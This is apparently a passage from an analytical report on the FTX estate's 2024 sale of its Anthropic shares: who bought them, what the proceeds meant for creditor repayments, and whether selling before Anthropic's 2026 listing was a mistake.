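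Anthropic received none of the $500 million that ATIC paid, which went to the estate. Anthropic did not seek Gulf money for itself until more than a year later. In a memo that leaked in July 2025, Dario Amodei told staff that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest and that without it Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier of AI. *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments* reports that he wanted a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment" so that investors would not gain leverage over the company. He distinguished this from building large AI training centres in the Middle East, which Anthropic opposed. Anthropic did not say whether it had changed its mind about Saudi Arabia.

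By September 2025 Anthropic had acted on the memo, naming the Qatar Investment Authority, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, as a "significant" investor in a $13 billion round that valued the company at $183 billion. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) called Middle Eastern sovereign wealth a source of capital that Anthropic had previously ignored. This is fair as a description of Anthropic's own fundraising, which had not previously sought money from Gulf governments, but the company had already accepted Abu Dhabi as a shareholder more than a year earlier.

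### The foundations

Three of the March buyers were philanthropic organizations. The Ford Foundation, one of the largest foundations in the United States, spent $5 million. Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, spent $1.5 million through a limited liability company. The Nathan Cummings Foundation, a family foundation in New York, spent $1 million.

The contract does not state what any of the buyers hoped to achieve. The best clue is that Roy Swan, the Ford Foundation's director of mission investments, signed for Ford. Foundations use that term for investments meant to serve their charitable purposes as well as earn a return, so Ford probably saw the purchase as more than a way to grow its endowment. It is unclear whether Ford wanted a voice in how Anthropic develops AI or simply approved of the company. A return would also have been a good reason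 to buy, since it would pay for future grants.

Another buyer, Constitutional AI Governance Fund 2, spent $18 million. It takes its name from constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training models on a written set of principles, but the contract gave the fund no governance role.

### Influence over Anthropic

The contract gave none of the buyers a seat on Anthropic's board or a say in its policies. Each took on the same shareholder rights and limits that the estate had held. It is unclear whether the shares carried general voting rights.

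If the shares carried voting rights, the sale weakened their influence by dividing them among dozens of holders. The estate had held 7.84% of Anthropic as one block. ATIC bought less than two fifths of that block, and the three philanthropic buyers together bought about 0.04% of the company. Holders with different aims would find it hard to vote together, and even the largest would need many others to vote with it to affect a decision.

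The contract let buyers of at least half the shares act for the whole group, and ATIC was buying 56.6%. ATIC could therefore have agreed with the estate to cancel the March sale for all 24 buyers without the consent of the other 23. This power gave ATIC no say in how Anthropic was run.

In 2025, Amodei worried about the leverage investors gain when a company needs their next investment. ATIC gained no such leverage by buying from the estate, because the money didn't go to Anthropic and Anthropic had no reason to fear losing it.

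## What the sale gave creditors, and whether it came too early

The estate put the $1.34 billion from the Anthropic shares into the pool it used to repay FTX's creditors. The court measured FTX's debts to them in dollars, at the prices of November 2022.

### Claims at November 2022 prices

US bankruptcy law fixes the size of each creditor's claim as of the petition date, which for almost all the FTX companies was 11 November 2022. Judge Dorsey applied this rule to customers' cryptocurrency in an order of 7 February 2024, two weeks before he approved the Anthropic sale. The US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware confirmed the repayment plan that October in its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law and Order*, which also lists a separate ruling on the prices of four lesser-known tokens.

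The date was bad for most customers. Bitcoin then traded near $16,000, according to Unchained's *FTX to send roughly $900 million to creditors in fifth distribution*, so a customer with ten bitcoin on the exchange had a claim for about $160,000. By the end of July 2026 the estate had paid customers with large claims 105% of their claims, or about $168,000 for this customer. On 20 November 2026 bitcoin traded at about $58,800. The ten coins would have been worth about $588,000, and $168,000 would have bought fewer than three.

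This customer was repaid in full in dollars but ended up seven coins short, because the estate defined payment "in full" as the account's value in November 2022. Many customers wanted their coins back. Rowe (2024), in *FTX just sold nearly $2 billion of SOL at a steep discount*, quotes one of them, Sunil Kavuri, who argued at Bankman-Fried's sentencing that the assets belonged to customers and that they should get the gains.

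The estate could not have returned everyone's coins, because FTX's international exchange held only a small fraction of the coins it owed. Fixed prices also protected customers who had kept dollars on the exchange. If claims had risen with the market, bitcoin holders would have taken a growing share of a limited pool at those customers' expense. That argument became weaker once the pool was big enough to cover everyone's claims.

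### What the sale added

On the day Dorsey approved the sale, the estate had $6.4 billion in cash, according to Bloomberg's *FTX Cash Pile of $6.4 Billion Set to Jump* (2024). Selling the Anthropic shares added about a fifth to that. By May 2024 the estate expected to have $12.8 billion in cash when its reorganization plan took effect, against about $11.2 billion of claims from customers and other non-government creditors. These figures come from FTX's *Disclosure Statement for Debtors’ Joint Chapter 11 Plan of Reorganization* (2024), an early version of the document creditors received before voting on the plan.

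Five months before Dorsey confirmed the plan, Forkast estimated the whole pool at $14.5 billion to $16.3 billion, including assets controlled by liquidators in the Bahamas. On that estimate, the Anthropic shares supplied 8% to 9% of the money available. They brought in about 12 cents for every dollar of non-government claims.

Creditors would probably have got their principal back without the shares. If the $12.8 billion forecast counted both sales, taking them out leaves about $11.5 billion, still slightly more than the claims. But little would have been left for interest. The plan promised most creditors 9% a year from the petition date until the estate paid them, as long as the money lasted. The estate estimated this interest at about $1.8 billion up to September 2024 and another $0.9 billion after that, so the Anthropic money equaled about half of the expected interest.

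### The payments

The estate first paid people with claims of $50,000 or less, a group that included about 98% of customers. Value The Markets' *FTX Provides Update on Creditor Distributions and Restructuring Process* puts these payments at about $1.2 billion. AlexaBlockchain reported the second round, which was much larger. SolanaFloor's *FTX Recovery Trust to distribute $2.2B in fourth payout* covers the fourth, which brought US customers to 100% of their claims. FTX (2026) announced the fifth in July.

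| Payment | Amount | Total paid so far on larger claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From February 2025 | about $1.2 billion | none (small claims only) |
| From 30 May 2025 | over $5 billion | international customers 72%, US customers 54% |
| September 2025 | $1.6 billion | US customers 95%, general creditors 85% |
| March 2026 | $2.2 billion | international customers 96%, US customers and general creditors 100% |
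| From 31 July 2026 | about $900 million | all customers 105%, general creditors 103% |

The five rounds of payments total roughly $10.9 billion. People with small claims have received 120% of their claims, which is about the original amount plus 9% annual interest from November 2022 to February 2025.

Larger customers are still waiting for most of their interest. Assuming each payment reduced the principal first, an international customer had earned interest of about 25% of the original claim by July 2026 but had received only 5%. The 2024 disclosure statement forecast that these customers would get 127% to 142% of their claims. Any extra money from the Anthropic shares could therefore have gone first toward the unpaid interest.

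### Anthropic's listing and the value of the old stake

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company had proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share, which valued it at roughly $1.4 trillion at the top of the range. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report by the news site Decrypt.

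Estimates of what the estate's old holding would now be worth differ by tens of billions of dollars:

| Method | Value of the old holding |
| --- | --- |
| 7.84% of a $1.5 trillion company | $117.6 billion |
| Number of shares × proposed price of $70 to $78 | $31.2 billion to $34.7 billion |
| Number of shares × first day's closing price | $43.3 billion |

The $117.6 billion figure comes from EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026), which acknowledges that the figure does not account for dilution after 2024.

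Counting shares avoids this problem but requires knowing how many current shares each old share became. Huxiu's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026) values the holding at over $30 billion at the proposed price. But the estate's 44.54 million shares would be worth only $4.3 billion at $97.17 each. For the holding to be worth $43.3 billion, each old share must have become ten.

Anthropic very likely split its shares ten for one, which its prospectus could confirm. At $78 a share, a $1.4 trillion company has about 18 billion shares, compared with roughly 568 million in early 2024. Without a split, Anthropic would have had to issue enough new shares to increase the count more than thirtyfold. With a ten-for-one split, new issues would have roughly tripled the count, and the estate's old holding would be about 2.5% of the company. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, that holding would be worth about $37 billion, not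 $117.6 billion.

The best estimate is therefore $43.3 billion, about 32 times what the estate received. The estate might not have been able to turn the shares into that much cash, because early shareholders usually agree not to sell for some months after a listing, and trying to sell 445 million shares at once would probably have pushed the price down.

### Bankman-Fried's complaint

Three days before the listing, the *New York Times* published an interview in which Bankman-Fried criticized the administrators who took over FTX. Grigera Naón writes that Bankman-Fried was frustrated by the sale of the shares, but reports no reply from the estate. Bankman-Fried has an interest in the question, since a richer estate would support his claim that FTX always had enough to repay its customers.

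The estate gave its reasons for selling in FTX's 2024 disclosure statement. It said it aimed to turn assets into cash until it had ensured a full recovery for creditors, and that the directors wanted to move quickly because creditors had lost the use of their money.

A 32-fold rise makes any earlier sale look very bad. To show that the estate made a mistake, Bankman-Fried would need to show that it could have waited, that creditors would have accepted the risk, and that there was good reason in 2024 to expect such a rise. Customers lost out only if the gain would have gone to them.

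### Whether the estate could have waited

The estate could have waited, at least for a while, because the court had allowed it to sell in stages and the disclosure statement says it might hold some assets until market conditions were suitable. It was still paying creditors in July 2026, four months before Anthropic listed, so it could have kept the shares until the listing without holding the bankruptcy open for years just to do so.

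But the estate had a good reason to sell in March 2024. A month earlier it had $6.4 billion in cash, far less than the $11.2 billion of claims it later estimated. It could not yet be sure of repaying everyone, and the Anthropic shares were among its most valuable assets.

The second sale is harder to defend. By 7 May the estate was forecasting $1.6 billion more cash than it needed for non-government claims. It filed the sale of its last 15.07 million Anthropic shares more than three weeks later. Even if the forecast already counted the proceeds, the estate could have kept those shares and still expected to repay everyone's principal. At the closing price on 19 November 2026, the shares would have been worth about $14.6 billion.

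But the estate couldn't be certain of its surplus in May. Creditors had filed claims for a nominal 27.3 quintillion dollars. Nearly all of that was duplicated or absurdly inflated, but the estate still had to eliminate it claim by claim. The plan also created a trust to sell the remaining assets and distribute the cash, which made it poorly suited to holding a risky long-term investment in one start-up. The estate might have given creditors the shares instead, but that would have made a very large number of people shareholders and apparently required Anthropic's consent.

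### What creditors would have accepted

Creditors could object to the share sales but did not vote on them. They did vote on the repayment plan, and Octus' *FTX Group Plan Proponents Support Confirmation of ‘Remarkable’ Plan* reports that every class entitled to vote accepted it. The vote shows that they preferred the plan to carrying on without one, but it is little evidence of how they would have felt about keeping the shares, because the estate had sold them all by then.

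Some creditors would certainly have taken the risk. Louis d'Origny, an FTX customer who founded a platform for buying creditors' claims, told Rowe that the estate should have sold its cryptocurrency gradually. Other creditors had put much of their savings into FTX and needed the money. People who trade cryptocurrency may like risk more than most, but they had not chosen Anthropic the way they had chosen their coins.

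Keeping the shares was also less risky than it might seem. If the estate had kept all of them and they had become worthless, creditors would have lost about 12 cents per dollar of claims, and on the May forecast most of that would have come out of their interest. Waiting had a cost even if the shares held their value, because $1.34 billion of unpaid claims would have earned about $300 million in interest at 9% a year by the time of the listing. A cautious creditor could reasonably have agreed to keep a third of the shares. Keeping all of them in March 2024, before full repayment looked likely, would have been much harder to justify.

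### What anyone knew in 2024

The buyers presumably expected Anthropic to grow, but they paid only about $30 a share. If the split was ten for one, each of those shares was worth about $972 at the close on 19 November 2026. A bidder confident that the shares would reach even a tenth of that value could have offered twice the sale price and still expected a large profit, but apparently nobody did.

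Much of the growth also came long after the sale. According to Grigera Naón, Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier. Even the earlier quarter came more than a year after the estate sold its last shares.

In 2024 it was reasonable to expect the shares to rise, which was a fair argument for keeping some of them, but the estate could not have planned around a rise this large. The estate's other famous early sale shows the same problem with hindsight. Basis Desk reports that in 2023 the estate sold a $200,000 stake in Anysphere, a young software company, at cost, and that SpaceX later reportedly agreed to buy the company at a $60 billion valuation. People remember these sales because the companies did so well, and they have less reason to remember shares that lost value after the estate sold them.

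### The Solana sale

Critics have a better case against the estate's sale of Solana, a cryptocurrency. In spring 2024 the estate sold about two thirds of its $2.6 billion holding at $64 a token, a 64% discount to the market price of around $177, raising up to $1.9 billion. The Anthropic shares, by contrast, sold for close to the company's valuations at the time.

Part of the discount was unavoidable because the tokens were locked, so buyers could not resell them straight away, and the estate was selling a huge number of them. Thomas Braziel, a broker of bankruptcy claims, told Rowe that the discount was "just the market" and that he expected it to shrink in later sales. But he also pointed to a conflict of interest. The estate had hired one part of Galaxy Digital, a cryptocurrency company, to manage its coin sales, and another part of Galaxy was among the buyers. Creditors could object to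 both the discount and the conflict on the day of the sale, without knowing future prices.

Whether the Solana sale looks terrible or sensible depends on the date of comparison. Solana reached $293 in January 2025, more than four times what the estate got. By 20 November 2026, the day after Anthropic's first day of trading, it had fallen to $68.50. If the estate had held on until then, it would have gained 7% in over two and a half years, before any rewards for holding the tokens, and would have owed creditors far more than that in interest. The same policy of waiting would have multiplied the Anthropic money 32 times.

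### Who would have received the gain

If the estate had kept the Anthropic shares until the listing, it would have had about $42 billion more, nearly four times all non-government claims. The May 2024 disclosure statement sets out who was in line for a surplus. The estate was still negotiating some of the terms, so the amounts are only a guide:

1. Creditors would first have received the rest of their 9% interest. On the payments made by July 2026, that was about $2 billion.
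2. Government agencies came next, with claims of about $8.9 billion. Most of this belonged to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a market regulator that had sued FTX for fraud. The estate proposed that the CFTC's money should go into a special fund for customers and people who had lent cryptocurrency to Alameda.
3. The tax authority, the IRS, had a further claim of $685 million. It could also have claimed tax on the gain itself, which the plan ranked ahead of this older debt.
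4. Investors who held FTX's own preferred shares came last, with about $2 billion.

Customers with large claims would have gained a lot from this. If the CFTC's claim had stood at $8.7 billion, the special fund could have paid them and the cryptocurrency lenders almost another dollar for each dollar of their claims. The customer with ten bitcoin would have received about $358,000 in all, enough to buy six bitcoin at the November 2026 price.

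Customers with small claims, who made up the great majority of FTX's customers, would have received nothing more from a later sale unless a richer estate had led to a different plan. The plan gave them their money back with interest up to the first payment, but no share of the special fund. Their total stayed at 120% while other creditors' payments rose.

It might well have. The claims on the list come to less than $14 billion, which leaves about $28 billion before any tax on the gain. In an ordinary bankruptcy, whatever remains after creditors are paid in full goes to the shareholders, and Bankman-Fried had been FTX's largest shareholder. The draft plan gave ordinary shareholders nothing, but it was written on the expectation that no money would be left for them. It also forecast nothing for the preferred shareholders, who had nevertheless received $95 million by July 2026. With $28 billion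 to divide, government agencies, shareholders and customers would all have had reason to fight over the terms.

Some of the customers' share would also have gone to people who had never used FTX. Unchained notes that many creditors sold their claims years ago to funds that specialize in the debts of failed companies. Those creditors gave up any later gain when they sold, whatever the estate did with its Anthropic shares.
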